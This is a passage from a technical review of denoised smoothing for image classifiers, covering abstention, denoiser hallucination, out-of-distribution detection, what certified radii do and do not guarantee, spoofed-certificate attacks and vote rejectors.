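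For plain denoised smoothing on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, over-smoothing accounted for errors on 43.8% of the images and over-confidence for errors on 7.6%. These two figures and the certified accuracy at radius 0 (48.6%) add up to 100%, so the first group seems to include images whose correct label was the most common prediction but not a majority. CERTIFY uses the same threshold of one half, so it would abstain on nearly all of the first group and return a wrong label for most of the second. On familiar images, abstention therefore catches about 85% of the failures at this noise level. That share is much higher than one would expect from the input 4, but familiar images that become hard to recognise under noise are more like the input 0.

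Jeong and Shin use abstention in a cascade that starts with the heaviest noise and accepts the winning label if its vote share exceeds one half. Otherwise it tries the next lighter noise, and it returns ABSTAIN only if no level produces a majority. They call ABSTAIN an "artificial class", but no noisy copy can vote for it, so it is not an uncertain class in the sense used here. The certificate holds within a radius where the models at heavier noise levels provably can't reach a majority for a different label.

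The cascade repaired most of the errors with a low vote share and added confident ones:

| Method on CIFAR-10, heaviest noise σ = 1.0 | Errors with a vote share of at most one half | Errors with a vote share above one half |
|---|---|---|
| Plain denoised smoothing | 43.8% | 7.6% |
| Cascade | 5.0% | 14.5% |
| Cascade, denoiser penalised for repeated errors | 4.7% | 11.4% |
| Cascade, full fine-tuning | 3.6% | 16.8% |

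Each additional noise level gives a wrong label another chance to win a majority. To counter this, Jeong and Shin fine-tuned the denoiser with a penalty for cases where two noisy copies of an image receive the same wrong label. The penalty pushes the two predictions apart, so that the vote splits and the cascade can abstain instead of making a confident error. Used alone, the penalty reduced confident errors from 14.5% to 11.4%. The full version, which also rewards the correct label, certified larger radii on average but made more confident errors than the cascade without fine-tuning.

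An image that belongs to no class would also have up to three chances to reach a majority in this cascade. The penalty does not directly protect against this, because identifying which agreements are errors requires a correct label, and such an image has none.

The closest these experiments come to testing foreign images is a set of tests on unusual images of the known classes. Whenever the smoothed classifier abstained, Jeong and Shin substituted the ordinary classifier's label. At σ = 1.0, plain denoised smoothing with this substitution scored 77.2% on standard ImageNet images, 64.3% on ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes), and 32.0% on ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong). All of these images belong to one of the known classes. For an X-ray, which belongs to none of them, the same substitution would remove the only warning the system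 can give.

### Inventing content or just looking strange

Jang and colleagues count a denoised copy as hallucinated if the classifier no longer gives it the original image's correct label. Their fine-tuning method, FT-CADIS, skips these copies so that the classifier doesn't learn to label a picture of one thing as another. The paper shows ImageNet examples at σ = 1.0 in which one-step denoising has removed or replaced the main object, so the problem is not confined to multi-step denoising.

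The definition, however, covers two kinds of failure. A copy may have lost its content, or the classifier may fail to recognise content that remains, because denoised images differ from its training data. Jang and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility and sort the copies again at every training step, as the classifier adapts to denoised images. Early in training, some images have no acceptable copy, so the method keeps their highest-scoring copy for the correct label.

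The effect of the selection was tested on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.0. The average certified radius assigns a radius of zero to every wrong answer.

| Fine-tuning | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-CADIS | 0.784 | 48.1% | 32.5% |
| Hallucinated copies kept in the main objective | 0.726 | 52.4% | 31.2% |
| Hallucinated copies kept in the adversarial objective | 0.374 | 11.2% | 10.2% |
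| All copies, ordinary training | 0.633 | 54.4% | 28.1% |

The adversarial objective trains the classifier on deliberately difficult versions of the denoised copies. FT-CADIS applies it only to images whose copies all keep the correct label. Without that restriction, accuracy dropped to about the level of random guessing among ten classes. Leaving the hallucinated copies out of the main objective helped less. It raised the average radius but lowered accuracy at radius 0 by about 4 points.

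Hedayatnia and colleagues added noise to 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, denoised them in one step and measured their distance from the originals, both pixel by pixel and with a network that approximates human judgements of similarity. Both distances grew steadily with the noise. The denoised copies were still closer to the originals than the noisy copies were, so the denoiser helps, but it leaves a shift that the classifier was not trained on.

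Fine-tuning the classifier reversed much of the harm from this shift. On 500 CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0, certified accuracy was 23.0% with an unmodified classifier, 42.8% after fine-tuning on ordinary denoised images and 46.6% after fine-tuning on the most misleading ones. The denoiser was the same each time, and fine-tuning the classifier could not have restored information that denoising had destroyed, so a large part of the original loss must have come from the classifier not having been trained on denoised images. These results don't show that hallucination is rare, because the remaining loss may be due to lost content, the limits of a small classifier, or both.

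This remedy could help or hurt with foreign inputs. A classifier trained on denoised images may classify them more accurately. But it has also been trained to give ordinary labels to increasingly odd pictures, which might make its votes on an X-ray more consistent without making them more meaningful. Neither the definition of hallucination nor certified accuracy could reveal this, because both require a correct label.

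### Reconstruction error on foreign images

A separate line of research does test diffusion models on foreign images, using reconstruction error to detect them. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, trained a diffusion model on one dataset and then gave it images from others. They added noise to each image at 100 levels and reconstructed it from each level in several steps. They compared the reconstructions with the input using squared error and a network-based measure of visual similarity, standardised the results against familiar images, and averaged them into one score.

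They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random foreign image gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. They also tested a simpler detector, which uses only the squared error at a single noise level and is based on an earlier method for finding local anomalies.

| Trained on | Foreign images | One noise level | 100 noise levels, two measures |
|---|---|---|---|
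| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 37.8% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) | 60.2% | 68.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 flipped vertically | 54.2% | 63.2% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 67.3% | 100% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |

The right-hand column shows that a diffusion model's reconstructions can contain plenty of information about whether an image is foreign. But the other column is more relevant to denoised smoothing, because both use a single noise level. Its first entry is worse than guessing, so the CIFAR-10 model usually reconstructed house numbers more accurately than the kind of image it was trained on. The two detectors differ in their measures as well as in the number of noise levels, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each difference contributed to the improvement.

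Graham and colleagues reconstruct in several steps, whereas denoised smoothing usually takes one. *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (2024) applies one-step reconstruction to satellite images and averages the error over several random draws of noise. Denoised smoothing computes almost exactly this before voting. The paper looks for differences at low noise levels because the familiar and unfamiliar inputs are both satellite images and so have a lot in common.

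Why would a model reconstruct foreign images better than familiar ones? Javid and colleagues show that this can happen even with an ideal denoiser. They split the difference in average error into two parts:

foreign error − familiar error = (V_foreign − V_familiar) + M.

V_foreign is the average squared error that an ideal denoiser built for the foreign images would leave on them, and V_familiar is the same quantity for the familiar images. M is the average squared distance between the outputs of these two denoisers on noisy foreign images. It is never negative, and it measures the error added by using the wrong denoiser. The term in brackets is negative when the foreign images are easier to denoise, and if its size then exceeds M, the foreign images have the lower error. House numbers are probably easier to denoise because they have large plain areas.

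In the cat and dog example, suppose the foreign inputs all equal 1.1. A denoiser built for them would always return 1.1 and make no error, so V_foreign is 0. V_familiar is 0.069 and M is 0.061, so an input at 1.1 has a slightly lower reconstruction error than a real dog at 1. The input at 1.1 is farther from the boundary, so the denoiser less often mistakes a noisy copy of it for a cat. Reconstruction error is therefore not a general test of whether an input is foreign, even though it clearly works for the input 4.

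The size of the predicted noise, which corresponds to the gap y − D(y), is not a reliable sign that an input is foreign. *NODI* (2024), which builds a detector from a diffusion model's noise predictions, warns that using only their size requires an assumption that is hard to satisfy, namely that more foreign inputs produce larger predictions almost everywhere. The input 0 is a counterexample because it is foreign but has a small gap.

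Javid and colleagues add a second signal from inside the denoiser. They nudge the noisy image in many random directions and measure how strongly one of the network's intermediate layers responds. They combine this sensitivity with the reconstruction error, using only familiar images to choose the layer and set the scale. The combination raised the average AUC by about 6 percentage points over the strongest earlier detector and ran more than 30 times faster. So the denoiser contains usable evidence about foreign inputs, but reconstruction error alone is not enough to extract it reliably.

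These detectors score images but don't certify labels. No published work appears to measure what plain denoised smoothing, which votes over the original labels, does with foreign images. Däubener and colleagues came close when they tested smoothed classifiers on 200 foreign images, but their vote included an uncertain class. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) also comes close, but it combines denoised smoothing with a separate detection task. It is therefore unknown how often the votes for an image like the X-ray would concentrate on one label, as they do for the input 4, and how often they would be spread out enough for CERTIFY to abstain.

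## What a certificate means when every input gets a label

If the votes for the chest X-ray do concentrate on one label, CERTIFY might return "lampshade" with a radius of 0.8. That is the largest radius possible at σ = 0.25 with 10,000 noisy copies, even for a photograph of a real lampshade.

### What CERTIFY guarantees

A certificate guarantees only that g's label stays the same within the radius, subject to the error rate α. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still uses the term in this sense. A certificate doesn't guarantee that the label is right, as Rosenfeld (2020) points out in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*. It also doesn't imply that any of the labels fits the image.

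The error rate α applies to each run of CERTIFY, not to each certificate it issues. CERTIFY almost always abstains on the exact boundary between two of g's labels, but any certificate it issues there is false. The guarantee also requires properly random noise. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes attacks on the random number generator that make the certified radius larger or smaller than it should be.

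A certificate for the smoothed classifier g implies almost nothing about the base classifier near the image. At σ = 0.5, noisy copies of an ImageNet picture land about 194 away from it, so a base classifier could label every image within distance 100 of a cat picture "dog" and everything farther away "cat". Practically no noisy copy would land in the "dog" region, so g would return "cat" with the largest radius that sampling permits. Real classifiers are unlikely to behave this way, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. If an operator certifies g but answers everyday queries with a single pass through the pretrained network, those answers have no guarantee. One exception is a base classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves such a classifier unchanged and that the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary.

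A perturbation larger than the certified radius may or may not change the label. Cohen and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier smoothed at σ = 0.25, using only images that it labelled correctly with a certified radius R. According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, they changed the label on 17% of the images with perturbations of up to 1.5R, and on 53% with perturbations of up to 2R. A stronger attack might have succeeded more often.

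The certified ball also excludes many changes that nobody would notice. Brightening every pixel value of an ImageNet picture by one step out of 255 moves the picture a distance of about 1.5, nearly twice the X-ray's radius of 0.8. This probably wouldn't change the label, but the certificate doesn't cover it.

### From a large radius to a trustworthy answer

It is tempting to read a large radius as a sign that the answer can be trusted. For the X-ray, the reasoning would go like this:

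1. CERTIFY returned "lampshade" with a radius of 0.8.
2. So g returns "lampshade" for every image within 0.8.
3. Anyone who tampered with the image changed it by less than 0.8, so g would also have returned "lampshade" for the untampered original.
4. The original belongs to one of the thousand classes.
5. g labels the original correctly.
6. So the image shows a lampshade.

The second line follows from the first by the theorem, apart from the small chance of a sampling error. The third line adds an assumption about the attacker. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove this step in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* for certifiers that never issue a false certificate. If an attacker can move an image by at most ε, and the received image has a certified radius of ε, then the original lies inside the certified ball and gets the same label. They conclude that the received image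 "is not an adversarial example". By this they mean that the attacker didn't change the label, though it may have been wrong from the start.

The fourth and fifth lines don't follow from the radius. For the X-ray, the fourth line is false, even though nobody has tampered with the image and the first three lines may all be true.

The certified label is wrong in this case. Every image within 0.8 of the X-ray also gets the label "lampshade", so an operator who checks the answer by altering the X-ray slightly and running it again will see the same label and may find that reassuring. A larger radius doesn't make the answer more believable either. In the one-dimensional example, the foreign input at 4 had a larger radius than the real dog. With an uncertain class, a guarantee could allow small changes to move the label to "uncertain" while still ruling out a change to another confident label. Plain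 denoised smoothing can't offer this guarantee because it has no uncertain class.

A certificate can still be evidence that a label is right if the image belongs to a known class. In Jeong and Shin's results for plain denoised smoothing on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, a label with more than half the vote was right about 86% of the time. Mangal and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on inputs where their labels were stable.

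The 86% share of majority labels that are right depends on which images arrive. At these rates, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images produce 486 correct majority labels and 76 wrong ones. If we add 1,000 foreign images and one in ten of them gets a majority label, the share that are right falls to 73%. If half of them do, it falls to 46%. In both cases the classifier is the same, and its certified accuracy on the benchmark is still 48.6%. Without measurements on foreign images, we don't know which of these figures is closer to the truth.

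### Certified accuracy and deployment

Certified accuracy avoids this problem because researchers compute it on test images whose labels they know. It therefore describes a population of images. Mangal and colleagues explain that if the deployed classifier receives images from the same population as the test set, and an attacker changes each one by at most ε, then the classifier's accuracy under attack is at least its certified accuracy at radius ε. This holds because each image that counts towards certified accuracy gets a correct label that no permitted change can alter, so the attacker can only cause errors on the remaining images.

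The proof assumes that every image has a true label, that permitted changes don't alter it, and that images with different true labels are at least 2ε apart. Mangal and colleagues argue that this separation is realistic for standard datasets. Without this separation, robustness would be hard to require, because an attacker could turn a picture of one thing into a real picture of another.

The test set also has to be large enough. Cohen and colleagues used 500 ImageNet images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, puts a percentage measured on that many images within about 6 points of the population's true value with 95% confidence.

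More images of lampshades and cats would narrow that margin, but they wouldn't help with the X-ray. It comes from a different population, and the true labelling that the proof relies on assigns it none of the thousand labels. In deployment, the operator doesn't know an incoming image's true label, or even whether it has one.

The operator often won't have a certificate for a given image. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture, compared with 0.15 seconds to get a label from PREDICT with 100 noisy copies, using a ResNet-50 and no denoiser. Mangal and colleagues think sampling-based methods require too much computation to issue certificates during use. A deployed system would therefore often run PREDICT, which returns no radius, and rely on certified accuracy measured beforehand. Its users would have a guarantee about average accuracy on images like the test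 images, but not about any individual answer.

Another common score, the average certified radius, is even further from measuring knowledge. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove that a classifier that always returns the same label can score arbitrarily high, given enough noisy copies. They compare this constant classifier with one that is right on every image, giving the correct label 90% of the vote, using two equally common classes and σ = 1. With 200 copies, the constant classifier scores 0.913 and the correct one scores 0.909. With 100,000 copies, the scores would be about 1.9 and 1.3.

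This happens because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Raising a vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues found that training methods with a higher average radius gave the correct label a smaller vote share on hard images than ordinary training on noisy images did. They recommend publishing the distribution of vote shares instead of the average radius.

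### Spoofed certificates

The third line of the argument, which limits how far an attacker can move the image, also fails if the attacker ignores the limit. The limit is meant to keep changes imperceptible, but Euclidean distance adds up small changes over the whole picture, so a change can exceed the limit and still be hard to see. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, used this to create images that look like the originals but have a wrong label and a large certified radius. They call this a spoofed certificate.

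An ordinary attack searches for a harmful change within a small ball around the input. Shadow Attack drops this size limit and uses three penalties to keep the change inconspicuous. The first keeps the change smooth by penalising differences between its neighbouring pixels. The second limits the average change in each colour channel. The third keeps the changes to red, green and blue similar, so that the attack mostly lightens or darkens parts of the picture. A stricter version makes the three colour changes identical by adding a single greyscale pattern.

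The wrong label must also win the vote by a wide margin. At each step, the attack adds noise to 400 copies of the altered image and adjusts the alteration so that the base classifier favours a chosen wrong label on average across them. This moves the image far enough into the wrong class for the classifier to label the noisy copies consistently. Ghiasi and colleagues tried every wrong label on CIFAR-10 and kept the best result, but tried only ten target labels on ImageNet to save computation. In one example, an altered picture of black swans is certified as a hook.

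On images where the smoothed classifier did not abstain, the colour version always found a successful change, and the greyscale version succeeded on 98.5% of them. The table compares the average radii for altered and natural images.

| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Spoofed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
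| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the spoofed radii are larger on average than those of natural images. Their figures show this on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet only at σ = 0.25, where the difference is very small. At the higher noise levels on ImageNet, the natural images have clearly larger radii, perhaps partly because the attack tried so few target labels.

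Requiring a minimum radius wouldn't reliably exclude spoofed images. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.12, the spoofed images' radii stay close to 0.22, while the natural images' radii vary widely around 0.14. A threshold of 0.20 would keep nearly all the spoofed images and probably reject most of the natural ones.

The weakness also affects certification methods that don't use smoothing. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked CROWN-IBP, which certifies a network by calculating how far a small input change can shift its outputs. With a permitted change of 8/255 per pixel value, the smaller networks certified a wrong label for about 33% of the attack images, compared with a correct label for only about 28% of natural images.

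These experiments predate diffusion denoisers and used networks trained on noisy images, including one also trained on adversarial examples. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on DensePure, the multi-step form of denoised smoothing, using ImageNet images that the system had labelled correctly. Their attack, GhostCert, limits the Euclidean size of the change to an image and confines it to the parts that matter most to the classifier. The attacker knows the whole system, including the noise level.

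At σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on 30% to 100% of the images, depending on the size of the permitted change, while versions of Shadow Attack succeeded on 30% to 65%. An attack counts as successful whenever the image no longer receives a certificate for its original label. This appears to include abstentions, so 100% success does not necessarily mean that every image received a certificate for a wrong label. Vo and colleagues also report that the denoiser-based system was the most effective of the three defences they tested.

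It is also unclear how visible the changes were. In a user study, participants chose GhostCert's images as more natural than Shadow Attack's 58% to 74% of the time, depending on the size of the change. This comparison doesn't show whether people would notice an altered image on its own.

One published example shows how small a region a certificate protects. The original image had a certified radius of 0.40, and the altered image, at a distance of 4, had a certified radius of 1.23 around a wrong label. Both certificates can be true because the two balls don't overlap. If the images were less than 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63 apart, the balls would overlap and g would have to give two labels to the same image. If the certificates are true, a spoofing attacker must therefore change the image by at least the sum of the two radii. However, a change of 1.63 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture is only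 about one brightness step per pixel value.

Rejecting every input without a certificate creates a different weakness, because an attacker can disrupt the service just by making the classifier abstain. When Vo and colleagues aimed for a particular wrong label on a smoothed ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5, changes of size 2 rarely produced a certificate for that label but made the classifier abstain on 84% of the images.

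### Does certification imply security?

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, argue that researchers oversell certificates by presenting them as protection against adversarial examples. An image that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate too, so having one doesn't show that an image is clean. The radius bounds the distance to the nearest image that the classifier labels differently. Calling this the distance to the nearest adversarial example assumes that the certified image is clean and its label correct. Cullen and colleagues worry that non-experts will make this assumption without realising it.

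Cullen and colleagues show that certificates can help an attacker. Their attack uses the certified radius around the original image to rule out where not to search, and jumps past it. Once it finds an image with a wrong label, it certifies that image too, and uses the new radius to work out how far the image can move back towards the original while keeping the wrong label. Compared with similar attacks, this one found the smallest successful change 74% more often and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. They conclude that operators should keep certificates and vote shares secret, which would also stop users from seeing the radius as reassurance.

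The best defence of these certificates is that they were only ever meant to guarantee stability. Cohen and colleagues defined a certifiably robust classifier as one whose prediction is provably constant around an input, and Ghiasi and colleagues accept that spoofed certificates are technically correct. Mangal and colleagues defend the Euclidean ball as a minimum requirement. They argue that nobody can formally specify which images look alike to a person, and that a second network trained to judge similarity could itself be fooled. A proof about a ball also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet, while a defence tested only against known attacks may fail against new ones.

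Stability can be valuable even when the label might be wrong. Rosenfeld makes this point about attacks on training data, where a certificate guarantees that an attacker who could make only limited changes to the data could not have changed the decision. If a certified loan or parole decision is wrong, such an attack is not the reason: "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". The same holds for small changes to an image. The certificate on the X-ray shows that slight tampering did not produce the label "lampshade", but that is of little use to a radiologist.

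This reply is convincing when the attacker can make only small changes and the input is known to belong to one of the classes. Even then, as Shpilevskiy and colleagues note, smoothing certifies only against small attacks and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Cullen and colleagues' criticism applies mainly when the attacker isn't limited to small changes. Even without an attacker, an open stream of images can include some that belong to none of the classes, and plain denoised smoothing doesn't check for them. The operator has to control which images reach the classifier or add such a check.

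## Rejecting noisy samples while still labelling the input

In *Denoised Smoothing with Sample Rejection for Robustifying Pretrained Classifiers*, Sheikholeslami, Lin and colleagues (2022) extended denoised smoothing with a rejector, a second network that inspects each noisy copy. It can decline any single denoised copy, which then casts no vote. The image still receives one of the ordinary labels, so they call the result a "smoothed classifier without rejection".

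Sheikholeslami and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy on familiar images rather than detect foreign ones. They found that a pretrained classifier is often quite uncertain about denoised images, which lowers its natural accuracy, or accuracy on images that nobody has attacked. Removing the uncertain votes can change the winning label. Suppose a picture of a cat gets 45% of its votes for "cat" and 55% for "dog", and many of the "dog" votes come from copies that the denoiser has spoiled. If the rejector discards enough of those copies to cut the share of "dog" to 35%, "cat" correctly wins.

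Däubener and colleagues describe the rejector as an additional classifier that needs little compute, and the operator doesn't have to retrain the whole system to use it. On CIFAR-10, Sheikholeslami and colleagues report considerable gains in natural accuracy with no loss of robustness, especially at medium and high noise levels. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, add that the gains came with DnCNN and MemNet, two denoisers from 2017 that need little compute. A diffusion model denoises better, so there is probably less room for a rejector to improve accuracy. There would still be some room at high noise, where an unmodified classifier mislabels many images that a diffusion model has denoised.

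### How discarded votes can enlarge the radius

The denoiser, classifier and rejector together form a base classifier with one extra output, "reject". The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so it also limits how fast the share of rejected copies can change. The smoothed classifier ignores that share and returns whichever ordinary label has the most votes.

CERTIFY's shortcut of giving one rival all the votes that A does not get would make rejection pointless, because every rejected copy would count against A. Sheikholeslami and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that a rejected copy is not a vote for the rival either. Both Däubener and colleagues and Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, give their bound on the runner-up's share as

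p_B ≤ 1 − (p_A + p_reject),

where the shortcut has only p_B ≤ 1 − p_A. Putting the tighter bound into the formula for the radius gives

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) + Φ⁻¹(p_A + p_reject)).

However many labels there are, estimating this radius requires only two lower confidence bounds, one on the share of copies labelled A and the other on the share either labelled A or rejected.

The table shows how the radius changes when the rejector removes votes from A and from its rival, B.

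| Shares before (A / B) | Removed (A / B) | Shares after (A / B) | Radius before | Radius after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.84σ | 1.06σ |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.1 | 0.84σ | 0.90σ |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0 | 0.7 / 0.1 | 1.28σ | 0.90σ |

Removing 0.1 from both A and B enlarges the radius because Φ⁻¹ is steeper at small shares than near one half. Cutting B from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers Φ⁻¹ by 0.44, while cutting A from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers it by only 0.32. If the rejector removes 0.1 from B, it can remove as much as 0.14 from A before the radius falls below its original 0.84σ.

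A rejector that removes only correct votes shrinks the certified radius. In the last row, A starts with 0.9 of the votes, and the radius falls from 1.28σ to 0.90σ. The remaining votes are the same as in the row above, 0.7 against 0.1 with 0.2 rejected, so you can't tell from these shares alone whether the rejector helped.

Däubener and colleagues find a similar pattern when the vote includes an uncertain class. The radius is more likely to grow if A's original share is low, or if the uncertain region lies mainly on the runner-up's side of the decision boundary.

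Rejection also reduces statistical abstention. With the tighter bound, A needs more than half of the copies the rejector keeps, rather than of all copies. In the earlier 40/30/30 vote, CERTIFY abstained regardless of the number of copies. If the rejector discarded the copies that voted for the third label, the rule would certify A with a radius of 0.14σ, given enough copies. On familiar images, this can raise certified accuracy but not lower it.

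### Image strips that cast no vote

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) had already let a base classifier abstain on uninformative inputs. In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels inside a small square in any way, for instance by putting a sticker on a stop sign. The best version of the defense shows the base classifier one narrow vertical strip of the image at a time and blanks out the rest. For each strip, the base classifier votes for every label whose score exceeds a threshold, which may be several labels or none. The label with the most votes across all strips is the final prediction.

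A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 such strips, one starting at each column of pixels, so the program can count every vote, which makes the guarantee exact. If the patch is m pixels wide and each strip is s pixels wide, the patch touches m + s − 1 strips. At worst, the leader loses one vote and the runner-up gains one for each of those strips. The label is therefore safe if its lead exceeds 2(m + s − 1) votes.

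Levine and Feizi point out that abstaining works because they count each label's votes separately. With the usual shortcut, an abstaining strip would count against the leading label, and so would a rejected copy in denoised smoothing.

Abstaining can help on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits in images 28 pixels wide. Suppose 14 strips show part of the digit and vote correctly, while the other 14 are black. If the black strips have to vote, they may all choose the same wrong digit and tie the vote. If they abstain, the correct digit leads by 14 votes. With strips 2 pixels wide, a prediction needs a lead of more than 12 votes to withstand a patch 5 pixels wide, so this lead is enough.

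With strips and patches of these sizes, certified accuracy on MNIST was 53.22% with the threshold and 19.22% when each strip had to vote for its top label. Using wider strips raised the 19.22% to at most 22.20%. On CIFAR-10 the threshold made almost no difference, with 58.08% against 57.36%. Levine and Feizi suggest that a strip of a handwritten digit often contains no information, while a strip of a photograph always contains some. Part of the gain on MNIST may also come from letting a strip vote for several digits, because the experiment did not separate this effect from that of letting a strip abstain.

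Another version of the defence uses small square blocks instead of strips. With blocks of at most 3 by 3 pixels, forced voting gave 10.80% accuracy on MNIST, and every correct label was certified. With the threshold, accuracy was 9.76% and no label was certified. Both accuracies are about what a classifier would score by returning the same digit for every image. Most likely, the forced blocks all voted for one digit and so certified it, whereas with the threshold no block voted. Levine and Feizi's rule for ties returns the lowest-numbered class, so an image with no votes still gets a label.

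### Why rejected copies must stay in the total

Khilji and colleagues prove that computing vote shares from only the copies that the rejector keeps can certify a ball in which the label changes. In the 0.7 against 0.1 vote, A has 87.5% of the kept copies, which would give a radius of 1.15σ instead of 0.90σ. The theorem limits how fast the probability that a copy is both kept and labelled A can change. It does not limit the ratio of this probability to the share of copies kept, because that share also changes as the image moves.

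Calculating vote shares from only the samples that pass the filter can make the certified radius too large. In a simple example, each image is a single number and the noise has σ = 1. The filter keeps noisy copies below −1, which get label 0, and copies above 1, which get label 1. At the input −0.1, label 0 has 57.6% of the kept copies, and the ordinary formula turns this into a radius of 0.19. But the two labels are symmetric around 0, so the winner changes there, only 0.1 away from the input. As shares of all copies, the votes are 18.4% and 13.6%, which give a radius of exactly 0.1.

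The released code for AuditVotes, a certified defence from 2026, makes this error. It keeps a noisy copy only if the classifier's top probability is high enough, then divides by the number of kept copies. Khilji and colleagues ran its image classifier at σ = 0.25 with a threshold of 0.9. They compared the released calculation with a valid one that combines Sheikholeslami and colleagues' bound with separate bounds on each rival. The table gives accuracy at radius 0.5 on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of 2,021 images.

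| Calculation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, shares of kept copies (invalid) | 60.07% | 44.14% |
| Filter, shares of all copies | 32.02% | 17.52% |
| No filter | 39.17% | 23.95% |

The filter appears to add 21 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but with valid certificates it lowers the result by 7. Khilji and colleagues also searched for actual failures on 128 images chosen without looking at the model's output. For 12 of these images, they confirmed that the label changed inside the radius given by the invalid calculation.

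These results are compatible with the gains that Sheikholeslami and colleagues report. The AuditVotes filter discarded about half of all copies on CIFAR-10 with a fixed confidence threshold, and it probably removed many correct votes. A trained rejector may be more selective, and Sheikholeslami and colleagues mainly report gains in natural accuracy, not in certified accuracy at a large radius. Still, Khilji and colleagues compared nine settings of the confidence threshold and got the best results with no filtering. A rejector therefore has to be considerably better than a simple confidence threshold to be worth adding.

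Khilji and colleagues show that dividing by the number of kept copies is valid whenever the kept region is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. A rejector that discards doubtful copies between "cat" and "dog" usually fails this condition, because a line from a kept "cat" copy to a kept "dog" copy passes through the discarded region. If nothing is known about the region's shape, even a label that gets 99% of the kept copies has no guaranteed radius.

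For one filter with a known, non-convex shape, Khilji and colleagues derived larger valid radii than a label's share of all noisy copies allows. On 2,000 images from another CIFAR-10 variant, this raised the number correctly certified at radius 0.2 from 725 to 892, compared with 948 for smoothing without the filter.

### A label from 2% of the copies

In describing Sheikholeslami and colleagues' rule, neither Däubener and colleagues nor Khilji and colleagues mention a minimum share of copies that the rejector must keep for the image to get a label. Khilji and colleagues' own algorithm, which incorporates the rule, has no such minimum. It returns a label whenever the lower bound on that label's share exceeds the upper bound on every other label's share.

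Suppose the rejector discards 97.9% of the copies of an image, 2% vote for A and 0.1% vote for B. Then

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.02) − Φ⁻¹(0.001)) = (σ/2)(−2.05 + 3.09),

or about 0.52σ. This is roughly the radius that an ordinary 70/30 vote gives. With 10,000 copies, of which 200 vote for A and 10 for B, Khilji and colleagues' algorithm would allow for sampling error and return A with a radius of about 0.32σ at an error rate of 0.001. Even 20 votes for A would be enough for a certificate with a tiny radius if the rejector discarded the other 9,980 copies. CERTIFY without a rejector needs more than 5,000 votes for A.

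The certificate is valid because Gaussian noise limits how much each label's share can change over a short distance. Within 0.52σ of the image, the rejected share can grow, but A's share can fall only from 2% to about 0.5%, and B's can rise only from 0.1% to about 0.5%.

Levine and Feizi's defence could not issue such a certificate. A patch can turn an abstaining strip into a vote for the runner-up, so the leading label must be ahead by a large fraction of all strips. On CIFAR-10, with strips 4 pixels wide and a patch 5 pixels wide, it must be ahead by about half of the 32 strips.

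Returning a label on so few votes makes sense when the image shows one of the known classes. The 2% of copies that the rejector accepts may be the only ones that the denoiser restored properly, and their label may be the best available guess. For the chest X-ray, the same vote would produce "lampshade" with a valid certificate. A user who sees only the label and the radius would not know that the rejector had declined almost every copy.

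A rejector might also fail to discard copies of a foreign input. In the example with cats at −1 and dogs at +1, suppose a rejector receives only the denoised copies and discards those between −0.9 and 0.9. At σ = 0.5, it keeps practically every copy of the foreign input 4, because the denoiser moves them all very close to +1.

The rejector does react to the foreign input 0.3, discarding 46% of its noisy copies. Another 45% vote for "dog" and 9% for "cat", so the smoothed classifier returns "dog" with an exact radius of 0.3, just as it would without the rejector. If "reject" were an allowed output, it would narrowly beat "dog".

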